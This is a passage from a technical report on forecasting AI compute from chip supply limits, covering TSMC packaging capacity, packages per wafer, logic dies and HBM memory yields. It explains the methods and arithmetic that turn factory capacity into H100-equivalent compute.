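# Forecasting AI compute from chip supply limits: packaging, memory and fab capacity

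## How AI chips are made and how computing power is counted

AI compute is the computing power that companies use to build and run AI systems. Developers have improved their models partly by using more compute, and they are betting that this will keep working. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the data-centre investments that developers have announced at hundreds of billions of dollars. Forecasting how much compute will exist can therefore help predict how capable AI could become and how widely people could use it.

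One way to forecast AI compute is to estimate how many AI chips the semiconductor industry can make, convert that number into computing speed, and work out how large a model a developer could train with the chips or how much text its finished models could produce. This is feasible because only a few companies make the critical parts. It is informative because chip production "scales only as fast as the slowest link", as the research group Epoch AI writes in *What you need to know about AI chips*.

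AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors specialised for doing large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators.

### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator is a package of logic dies, which do the calculations, and stacks of fast memory, mounted on a layer of dense wiring that connects them. Different production lines make these parts, and a shortage of any one of them delays the finished product.

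A logic die starts as a small area of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a fabrication plant, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned plate, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. The fab repeats this layer after layer, over hundreds of steps. Another facility then usually cuts the wafer into rectangular dies. A process node is one generation of this technology, and designers have to design a chip for a particular node. The most important nodes for current accelerators belong to two families from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, N5 and N3 (also called "5 nm" and "3 nm"). Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, uses a process called 4N, which belongs to the N5 family despite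 its name.

Some dies come out defective, and the share that work is called the yield. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components gives a typical range of 50–85% at advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies. A wafer therefore produces fewer working dies when the dies are larger, both because fewer fit and because a smaller share of them work. The H100's die measures 814 mm², according to the hardware database TechPowerUp. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 86 such dies if no space were wasted. The real number is lower because rectangular dies leave unused space around the wafer's round edge.

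Lithography also limits die size. Current machines can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², at one time. This maximum is called the reticle limit, after the patterned plate, or reticle. The H100 is already close to it, and WikiChip notes that the next type of machine, High-NA EUV, will halve the field to 429 mm². A designer who wants more silicon in one accelerator than the limit allows has to join several dies together, which is a large part of why packaging has become so important.

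The memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Its makers stack dies of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stacks sit right beside the logic die so that the processor spends less time waiting for data. An H100 carries 80 GB of HBM and can read it at 3.35 terabytes per second. Nvidia's later B300 carries 288 GB, 3.6 times as much, so you can't tell from the number of chips alone how much memory they contain.

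Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks. TSMC's process for this, CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), places them on an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them, and places the interposer on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. Packaging lines also work on 300 mm wafers, but these hold interposers rather than logic dies. Figures in "wafers per month" therefore cause a good deal of confusion when they don't specify the kind of wafer. Packages are also getting larger. TSMC (2026) announced that it was producing CoWoS packages of 5.5 times the reticle size and planned to produce one of 14 times the reticle size in 2028, with room for about 10 large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a wafer has room for 14 interposers of the smaller size or 5 of the larger.

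Packaging has its own yield. When a package fails, the manufacturer usually loses the working logic die and the memory along with it, so Epoch AI includes packaging yield in its calculations for all three inputs.

Very few companies make AI chips or their key components. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators, but TSMC makes nearly all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of supply chain concentration, Akimitsu (2026) puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90% and Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92%. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all HBM, and the largest of the three holds about 57% of the market. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The Chinese company Huawei is the main exception to the reliance on TSMC. US export controls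 cut off its access to TSMC, so it has its accelerators made through a separate supply chain. A forecast that counts only TSMC's wafers will miss these accelerators, which were about 6% of those sold in 2025.

### Units of computing power

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations per second. Writers on AI often confuse the two, so it is worth checking which one a figure refers to.

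A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's datasheet (2024) lists the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, at 16-bit precision. According to a footnote, this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation, and the speed is half as high without it. Forecasters use the lower "dense" speed, which is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, often written 1e15. An H100 running at that speed for a full day would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A forecast based on the listed speed would overstate computing power by a factor of two.

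To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares dense 8-bit speeds. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, uses total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits. For the H100 this comes to about 15,800 at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision (990 × 16 or 1,979 × 8). The two methods give similar ratios for most chips, but not for a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16. If such a chip matched the H100 at 16 bits, it would count as one H100e by total processing performance but half an H100e in Epoch AI's database. H100e measures theoretical peak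 speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

The natural measure of compute also depends on its use. Training builds a model by running through vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, and a training run is measured in total FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It is measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes and generates. The same accelerators can do both, so a developer has to divide them between the two. More of the work has been shifting towards inference, partly because models now generate long intermediate steps before answering.

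H100e is a better guide to training than to inference. Producing text often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory than on how fast it multiplies, and Dean switches to memory bandwidth when estimating how many copies of a model a company could run. The two measures can diverge quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

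### The chain from factory capacity to AI work

Epoch AI's published formulas run from chips back to the inputs they consumed. Turned around, the same formulas give the number of accelerators that each input could support in a given period:

- from packaging: packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- from logic: logic wafers × accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield
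- from memory: gigabytes of HBM × packaging yield ÷ gigabytes per accelerator

Output cannot exceed the smallest of the three results. The input that produces the smallest result is the binding input, and adding more of the others does nothing until it grows. A full forecast then carries on from chips to AI work:

1. Factory capacity sets how many packaging wafers, logic wafers or gigabytes of memory the industry can supply in a period.
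2. Units per wafer, times yield, turn that capacity into parts that work.
3. The scarcest part fixes the number of finished accelerators.
4. Speed per chip converts accelerators into new computing power, the compute flow for the period.
5. Adding up past flows, then leaving out chips that have failed or are still waiting for a building and electricity, gives the usable compute stock.
6. One developer's share of the stock gives the compute it can use, including what it rents from others.
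7. Utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that real work achieves) times running time converts speed into an amount of work.
8. That work is either the FLOP of a training run or, after dividing by the computation each token needs, a number of tokens served.

An example with invented round numbers shows how these quantities multiply. Suppose that packaging limits production and that a line handles 10,000 wafers a month for a year, with 20 packages per wafer and a 95% yield. It produces 2.28 million accelerators. If each is worth 2.5 H100e, roughly Dean's figure for Nvidia's B200, the year's output is 5.7 million H100e. A developer that receives a tenth of this has 570,000 H100e. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the rate Dean assumes, would provide about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An actual forecast would also need to multiply by the share of the fleet used for a single training run,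 because a developer would not use all of it.

### Supply forecasts and trend extrapolation

An alternative to modeling chip supply is to fit a growth rate to past compute or spending and extend it. This is quicker, and a trend over several years already includes the industry's responses to earlier shortages, such as higher prices, redesigned chips and new production lines. A forecaster who lists today's bottlenecks can easily leave those responses out.

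A forecast that extends past growth depends on which years one picks. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over three years, the first rate would multiply quarterly additions by 216 and the second by about 16, and one can't tell from past growth alone which rate will last.

Trends in spending have another problem, because when an input is short, part of the extra spending raises prices without producing more chips. In 2025, demand for AI chips raised the price of memory for phones, cars and games consoles.

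Supply forecasts also rely on extrapolation. Dean's forecast, made in April 2025, multiplied growth in chip production (1.65-fold a year) by growth in chip efficiency (1.35-fold a year) to get growth in total compute of about 2.25-fold a year. The efficiency figure extended a historical trend. The production figure was based on a judgement that packaging and memory suppliers would expand faster than they had announced, and was then reduced to allow for harder manufacturing. But the method also gives a reason for growth to change. Dean expected logic wafers to become a limit after 2027 and to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same efficiency gains, total compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year, a slowdown that extending the earlier trend would not predict.

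The two methods should disagree when an input is close to full use and its supply cannot grow as fast as the trend requires. Suppose AI already uses a share *s* of an input, and each year AI's demand for it grows by a factor of *d* while its supply grows by a factor of *g*. If *d* is larger than *g*, AI will need all of the input after ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*d*/*g*) years.

Demand here has to be measured in units of the input, such as silicon area. Speed per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, but part of that rise comes from putting more silicon in each package, which uses more factory capacity. Dean's 1.35-fold figure is the yearly gain per unit of silicon area, so we divide growth in compute by that figure instead. If compute additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI's need for silicon area grows about 1.85-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35). For simplicity, we assume its need for packaging grows at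 the same rate.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest Western designers used about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025 and over 90% of packaging. If logic capacity grows 15% a year, the rate Dean gives, AI would need more than four years to use all of it. Packaging has much less slack, and how long it lasts is sensitive to small differences in growth rates. TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC unveils advanced packaging breakthroughs and 2nm roadmap at symposium*. At exactly 80%, the slack would last almost four years. At 60%, the rate Dean took from TSMC's earlier plans, it would last about nine months. After that, compute additions could grow only about 2.2-fold a year, and three years later the trend forecast would be roughly one and a half times the supply forecast.

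A similar ceiling applies to a single company, whose computing power can grow faster than the world's stock only while its share of that stock rises. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At those rates, OpenAI's share rises by a third each year. Dean put that share at about 5% at the end of 2024, so it would reach 100% in around a decade, though competition from other developers for the same chips would presumably stop the rise well before then.

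## Packaging capacity: from wafers per month to finished packages

Packaging has far less slack than logic fabrication, so a forecaster who misjudges packaging capacity will probably misjudge the number of accelerators too. To estimate that number, the forecaster needs to know how many wafers the packaging lines can process, how many packages fit on each wafer, and what share of the packages work. TSMC does not publish its packaging lines' wafer capacity, and fewer packages fit on each wafer as accelerators get larger.

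### How CoWoS works

The name Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate gives the order of the work. In the original version of the process, it runs like this:

1. TSMC makes a silicon wafer of interposers, with fine wiring on the surface and metal-filled holes running down into the silicon.
2. Machines place finished logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and bond them to the wiring with tiny bumps of solder.
3. A moulding compound fills the space around the chips, and a grinder thins the wafer from the back until it reaches the metal-filled holes.
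4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate assemblies, each with one interposer and its chips.
5. Another machine attaches each assembly to a substrate, and the finished package goes to testing.

The dies and memory stacks pass tests before step 2, but the joints between them can't be tested until they are made. By then solder and moulding compound hold the parts together, and taking a bad package apart to recover the good chips isn't practical, so a failure wastes those chips too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest Western designers used $8.3 billion of CoWoS packaging in 2025, along with $38.5 billion of logic dies and memory. On average, a failed package therefore wastes about $4.60 of other parts for every dollar of packaging.

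TSMC calls this version CoWoS-S. Its weak point is the silicon interposer, which is only 100 microns thick and more likely to crack as it gets larger (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). The interposer also has to be bigger than the reticle limit, so TSMC joins the patterns of neighbouring exposures. The largest such product in 2023, AMD's MI300, had an interposer about 3.5 times the reticle limit, which Patel and colleagues thought might be close to the maximum for a single piece of silicon.

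CoWoS-L replaces the large piece of silicon with an interposer made mostly of organic material with metal wiring, and uses small silicon bridges only where two dies need very dense connections. Nvidia moved to CoWoS-L for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, because each Blackwell package has two compute dies that exchange 10 terabytes per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up*, Nvidia also planned to convert existing CoWoS-S capacity to the new process. Such a conversion doesn't change the total wafers per month, but the line may produce fewer working packages while engineers learn the new process.

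Something like this happened with Blackwell. Epoch AI puts CoWoS-S yields at 95–99% and says that CoWoS-L yields started lower, until a change to one of the lithography masks fixed the main problem in late 2024. Yields now seem to be high even for very large packages. In August 2026, TSMC's head of advanced packaging, Jun He, said that yields for packages of 5.5 times the reticle limit were consistently above 98%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). For a mature process, yield is the smallest source of error in a forecast, because going from 95% to 99% adds only 4% more packages, while the other two numbers can be wrong by much more.

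### Estimating capacity that TSMC does not publish

TSMC talks about growth rates and new plants but gives no figure in wafers per month. Analysts piece one together from other evidence, such as what TSMC's equipment suppliers report, and usually quote it for the end of a year. Epoch AI takes these year-end figures, assumes that capacity grew in a straight line between them, and adds up the months in each quarter. Over a whole year, this comes to:

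wafers in the year = 12 × (capacity at the start + capacity at the end) ÷ 2

In 2025, for example, capacity rose from about 37,500 wafers a month to about 70,000, based on the midpoints of the analysts' ranges. The formula gives 645,000 wafers for the year, with 125,000 in the first quarter and 198,000 in the fourth. Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 would give 840,000, which is 30% too many. This mistake is easy to make because news reports nearly always quote the year-end figure.

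The result agrees with Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia used 377,000 wafers, or 58.5% of the supply, which implies a total supply of 644,000. The match is worse for 2024, where the formula gives 312,000 wafers and Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia imply a total of about 350,000.

The best-known series for the early years is in Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, which Epoch AI relies on for its year-end figures. The numbers for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts. For later years, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports investors' estimates. 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese finance site's copy of a Taiwanese report, gives a longer series from equipment makers, based on what TSMC has told them. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the same 2027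 figure to "market chatter". The only figure for 2028 comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of another Taiwanese report.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Estimate | Nenni |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Estimate | Nenni |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Estimate made in advance | Nenni |
| End of 2025 | 70,000 | Equipment makers' estimate | 东方财富网 |
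| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Investors' estimate | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | Over 130,000 | Equipment makers' estimate | 东方财富网 |
| 2027 | About 200,000 | Reported target, probably a minimum | 东方财富网 |
| End of 2027 | 240,000–260,000 | Rumour | 东方财富网 |
| "By 2028" | 260,000 | Reported plan | AsiaAI.FYI |

The figures up to 2025 are reasonably solid, but the 2026 figure has risen from the 88,000 that DIGITIMES expected in mid-2025 to over 130,000 now. The reports for 2027 and 2028 may disagree less than they seem to, because "by 2028" could mean the end of 2027. In that case, the plan for 260,000 and the rumour of 240,000–260,000 may well be the same piece of information.

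TSMC's public statements offer a partial check on the table. Jun He said that CoWoS capacity had nearly doubled each year for three years. In the table it grows about ninefold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2026, or slightly more than double each year, which is close to his figure. TSMC's forecast of more than 80% growth a year is an average from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Five years of 80% growth would multiply capacity by about 19, so 200,000 wafers at the end of 2027 would imply about 10,600 at the end of 2022, which is consistent with 13,000–16,000 a year later.

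But the average over those five years is a poor guide to growth in the last of them. If capacity goes from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027, it grows 54% that year. Reaching 260,000 a year later would take 30% growth. Applying 80% annual growth from the end of 2026 would give 421,000 wafers a month at the end of 2028, far above the figure in any of the reports.

TSMC could process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026, with capacity of 70,000 a month at the start of the year and 130,000 at the end. The total for 2027 is 1.98 million if capacity reaches 200,000 a month by the end of the year and 2.34 million if it reaches 260,000. The higher year-end capacity is 30% above the lower one, but the year's total is only 18% higher, because TSMC would process most of the year's wafers before the last additions arrive.

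The wafer count needs two corrections before it can be converted into a number of accelerators. The first accounts for the delay between packaging and sale. Epoch AI assumes that about eight weeks pass between a chip entering the packaging line and the sale of the finished accelerator, so accelerators sold in 2026 entered packaging between about November 2025 and October 2026. Capacity was lower over that period than in calendar 2026, which reduces the year's total by about 9%.

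Some wafers also carry products other than accelerators, such as networking chips, so a forecaster who assigns every wafer to accelerators will get the maximum number of accelerators. The share of other products may grow. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects processors for AI agents to take more of TSMC's packaging in 2027.

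### How many packages fit on a wafer

Epoch AI calculates the number of packages per wafer from geometry, which is simple enough to do by hand. It lays out the logic dies and the memory, assuming 11 × 11 mm for each HBM stack, and estimates the size of the interposer underneath. It then counts how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer, allowing for some loss at the edge.

An H100 package has one 814 mm² logic die and six positions for memory stacks, one of which holds a dummy piece of silicon. If the die is 26 mm wide, the widest that lithography allows, it is about 31 mm long. Three memory stacks in a row take up 33 mm, so they fit along each long side. The die and stacks together measure 48 × 33 mm. Adding 2 mm to each dimension for gaps and edges gives an interposer of 50 × 35 mm, or 1,750 mm², about twice the reticle limit.

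If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, the interposers have to fit in a circle 294 mm across, lined up in a grid so that a saw can cut between them. Rows of 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1 fit, for a total of 28 packages. Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's area would give 40.

For Blackwell, TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes two logic dies, each close to the reticle limit, and eight memory stacks. Side by side, the dies cover about 52 × 33 mm. Rows of four stacks above and below them add 22 mm, so the interposer is about 52 × 55 mm, or 2,860 mm². That is 3.3 times the reticle limit. LaPedus's *5 Takeaways From TSMC's Technology Symposium* gives the same size for a TSMC package with two processors and eight stacks. A wafer fits 16 of these interposers, enough for 16 packages, in rows of 3, 5, 5 and 3. Adding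 2 mm in each direction for gaps doesn't change the count.

At a 97% yield, a wafer would therefore produce about 27 working H100-size packages or between 15 and 16 Blackwell-size ones. The cost per package differs even more, because CoWoS-L wafers are more expensive. Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer and $17,000 for a CoWoS-L wafer, which works out to about $430 of packaging for an H100 and $1,060 for a Blackwell accelerator, before any losses.

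Epoch AI's totals allow a rough check of the method on another chip. Subtracting Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's shares of the 2025 wafers leaves about 47,000 for Amazon. After adjusting for the eight-week delay, about 1.2 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips went through packaging that year, or roughly 26 working packages per wafer. This is similar to the H100 result, but the two chips have different layouts, so it shows only that counts in the twenties are realistic for chips of that generation.

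### What larger packages do to the count

Between the 5.5-reticle packages of today and the 14-reticle ones due in 2028, TSMC (2025) planned a 9.5-reticle version for volume production in 2027.

Enlarging the interposer from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles multiplies its area by 1.73 and divides the number of packages per wafer by about the same amount. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity over the same period, the number of packages would rise by only 16% (2 ÷ 1.73 = 1.16). The reports describe roughly this doubling, from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028. The gain could be even smaller because whole packages have to fit on a round wafer. The usable circle holds nine square interposers of 5.5 reticles but only five of 9.5 reticles, so doubling the wafers would yield 11% more packages.

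Packaging capacity could therefore double while the number of accelerators hardly changes. Computing power would still grow, since each new accelerator would contain much more silicon. The next table gives the number of packages per wafer, calculated from the same kind of geometry, and the chips each package would carry. The 5.5- and 9.5-reticle layouts are from LaPedus, and the 14-reticle layout is from TSMC.

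| Package | Interposer area | Packages per wafer | Logic dies per packaging wafer | HBM stacks per packaging wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (1 logic die, 5 working stacks) | 1,750 mm² | 28 | 28 | 140 |
| Blackwell (2 dies, 8 stacks) | 2,860 mm² | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| 5.5 reticles (2 dies, 12 stacks) | 4,719 mm² | 9 | 18 | 108 |
| 9.5 reticles (4 dies, 12 stacks) | 8,151 mm² | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| 14 reticles (about 10 dies, 20 stacks) | 12,012 mm² | 2–3 | 20–30 | 40–60 |

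These layouts are examples of what TSMC's process can hold. Designers may use smaller interposers than the maximum or fill the spare area with other chips. Even so, packages per wafer fall about tenfold from the first row to the last, while large logic dies per wafer stay between 18 and 32.

Package size also matters more than the uncertainty about capacity. TSMC's 1.2 million wafers in 2026 would have room for 19 million Blackwell-size packages or 11 million packages of 5.5 reticles. Whether TSMC ends the year at 120,000 or 140,000 wafers a month changes the year's total by only about 10%.

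A count of packages is a bad unit for forecasting computing power. It is better to measure capacity in packaging wafers and convert it directly into H100-equivalents (H100e), using a separate figure for each product. Before yield losses, a wafer of H100s carries 28 packages, or 28 H100e. A wafer of Blackwell-generation B200s carries 16 packages worth 2.5 H100e each, or 40 H100e. Switching from H100s to B200s therefore lowers the number of packages per wafer by 43% but raises computing power per wafer by 43%.

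If a product's speed is not yet known, the best substitute is the area of logic silicon per packaging wafer multiplied by an assumed speed per unit of area, such as one projected from Dean's trend of 1.35-fold growth a year. A forecast that extends the growth in wafers, holds the number of packages per wafer fixed, and also applies the trend in speed per chip counts the same silicon twice, because part of that trend comes from larger packages.

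### Capacity outside TSMC

TSMC's CoWoS lines have been short of capacity since 2023, and some customers have gone elsewhere. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was still calling capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). The nearest alternatives are companies that package chips for others (OSATs). The main ones for accelerators are Taiwan's ASE, with its subsidiary SPIL, and the American company Amkor. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* names SPIL and Amkor as beneficiaries of TSMC's shortage, and AsiaAI.FYI adds the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC.

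Investors cited by TrendForce expect OSATs to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. TSMC's reported target for 2027 is also about 200,000, but that figure covers TSMC alone.

Adding the OSATs' wafers to TSMC's can also count the same package twice. An OSAT that does the whole CoWoS process adds new capacity, but one that does only the last step, attaching finished assemblies to their substrates, relieves TSMC of some work without producing any interposer wafers. The published totals don't make clear which kind of work they include. A cautious forecast might count the OSATs' share at half its stated size and then test how much the result depends on that assumption.

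Intel is the other important alternative. Like CoWoS-L, its EMIB process uses small silicon bridges, but it embeds them directly in the package substrate, so there is no separate interposer. According to TrendForce, Intel says the latest version, EMIB-T, can already make packages of more than 6 times the reticle limit, and it plans to pass 8 times in 2026 and 12 times by 2028. This is similar to TSMC's roadmap. But without an interposer wafer, EMIB capacity can't be added to a total in CoWoS wafers, so forecasters have to count it in packages of a stated size or in silicon area.

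EMIB-T's yield may also be a problem. Focus Taiwan reported a yield of about 90% in May 2026, compared with 98% for TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages. Each failed package also wastes its memory. If HBM is the scarce input, moving a product from CoWoS to EMIB-T at those yields would cut the number of finished accelerators by 8%. The move would help only while packaging is scarcer than memory. Intel's yield will probably improve, as CoWoS-L's did.

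TSMC also plans to build two advanced packaging plants in Arizona and wants to offer CoWoS there before 2029, according to Capacity's *TSMC's $1.5tn chip forecast signals decade of pressure* (2026). Work on the first plant was due to begin only in 2026, so Arizona will add little packaging capacity in 2027 and perhaps not much in 2028.

The larger change will be from round wafers to rectangular panels. Round wafers limit package size and waste much of their area (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026, *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*). The waste becomes severe when interposers reach the area of 14 reticles. At most three of that size fit on a wafer in a grid, and only if they are oblong, about 86 × 140 mm. Together they cover about half of the wafer.

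TSMC's answer is CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate), which uses 310 × 310 mm panels, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. A panel has 36% more area than a wafer, but the gain in packages is much larger. Ignoring gaps, a panel fits nine 9.5-reticle interposers instead of five, or six 14-reticle interposers instead of at most three.

CoPoS won't help soon. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production between 2028 and 2029, with Nvidia's Feynman generation as the first user. TechPowerUp reports an earlier pilot line, in 2026, but also expects mass production only around the end of 2028. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC is trying to speed up this schedule while it continues to expand CoWoS. But new packaging technology doesn't always arrive on time. In April 2025 TSMC scheduled SoW-X, a package the size of a whole wafer,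 for volume production in 2027, and a year later it gave the date as 2029.

A forecast to the end of 2028 can therefore leave panels out or include them as a small upside. After that, panels may be used to package a growing share of the largest accelerators, and a series measured in wafers per month will begin to understate packaging capacity.

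## Memory supply: from memory wafers to accelerators

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three makers of HBM, rarely disclose their output in gigabytes, so analysts have to infer it. Memory per accelerator also varies so much that even a correct estimate of total gigabytes can lead to the wrong number of accelerators.

### How HBM is made

Making a stack of HBM takes five main steps:

1. A fab makes DRAM dies on 300 mm wafers, leaving room on each die for vertical connections.
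2. Machines etch holes into the silicon, fill them with metal and grind the wafer until it is thin enough for stacking. The filled holes are the vertical connections, or through-silicon vias (TSVs).
3. The maker stacks 8, 12 or 16 dies on a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the processor.
4. It bonds the dies together. In SK Hynix's process, called MR-MUF, heat melts the solder between the dies and a moulding compound then fills the gaps.
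5. It tests the stacks and sends samples to the customer, who checks that they work in the finished accelerator before accepting large volumes. This last step is called qualification.

Some DRAM dies are defective from the start, others crack during thinning, and one bad joint can ruin a stack of otherwise good dies. If each layer has a probability *p* of being attached correctly, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per layer, 92% of 8-layer stacks work, 89% of 12-layer stacks and 85% of 16-layer stacks. At 97% per layer, the figures drop to 78%, 69% and 61%.

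Stacks with more layers also need thinner dies. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* puts the maximum stack height at 775 microns. That leaves an average of 86 microns per die with 8 layers and 46 with 16, counting the base die but not the joints. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) argues that such packaging problems increasingly limit the growth of HBM. Hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder, would save height, but SK Hynix is aiming to introduce it with HBM5, a later generation.

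### HBM4 yields, speeds and qualification

The newest generation in mass production is HBM4, which Nvidia uses in Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Samsung's HBM4 yield was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026, according to 第一财经's *三星电子HBM4近期良率据悉已达80%* (2026), a Chinese business news report. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* that it was close to 80% by August. An increase from 60% to 80% gives a third more stacks from the same wafers. Mature packaging lines have far less room to improve, so an accurate estimate of HBM yield improves a forecast more than an accurate estimate of packaging yield.

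Reports of yields often omit which losses the figures include. In late July, three weeks before the reports of 80%, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) put Samsung's HBM4 yield at about 70% and stated that the yield of the underlying DRAM dies had passed 80% early in the year. If the 70% covers everything from wafer to finished stack, about 88% of stacks survive bonding and testing (0.70 ÷ 0.80). If it covers only the stacking, 56% of the DRAM that Samsung makes for HBM4 ends up in a working stack (0.80 × 0.70), and the same wafers produce a fifth less memory than under the first reading.

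杨 (2026), in *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%*, relays a Korean newspaper's report of an SK Hynix HBM4 yield above 70% in November. SK Hynix has not published a number, though it told investors in October that yields had beaten its original plan. These figures are too imprecise to show which of the two companies is ahead.

Yield also depends on the pin speed the customer wants. Pin speed is the rate at which each of a stack's data connections transfers bits. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 of these connections, so at 11 gigabits per second it transfers about 2.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for an entire H100. A stack that runs reliably at only 9 gigabits per second is fast enough for only some customers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia wanted about 11 gigabits per second and that memory makers found this hard to reach at acceptable yields. Micron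 was further behind than the two Korean companies.

TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) gives the memory speed of Nvidia's Rubin as 8–11.7 gigabits per second (Gb/s). For Rubin Ultra, the next version, Nvidia wants 14–16 Gb/s, which would require the improved HBM4E. If HBM4E isn't ready in time, a refined HBM4 would reach only 11–12 Gb/s. Faster memory is especially useful for serving models, so Nvidia has a reason to accept somewhat lower volume to get it.

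A customer's qualification tests can hold back memory that already works in the supplier's own tests. Samsung had to adjust its process and send new samples before a major customer certified its HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, according to TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM*. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* that SK Hynix began mass-production shipments of 12-layer HBM4 stacks to Nvidia only at the end of June 2026. A forecast for a particular accelerator should count only the suppliers that have passed, or are likely to pass, its designer's tests. Memory that fails one customer's tests may still suit another, so excluding unqualified suppliers usually changes an industry-wide forecast less.

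### How much wafer capacity HBM uses

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further with HBM4E. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Stacy Rasgon of the research firm Bernstein also puts it at three or four, compared with the DDR5 memory in PCs and servers. HBM needs more capacity because its vertical connections take up space on each die and stacking lowers yield. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections, which makes the die larger still, according to I-Connect007's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%*.

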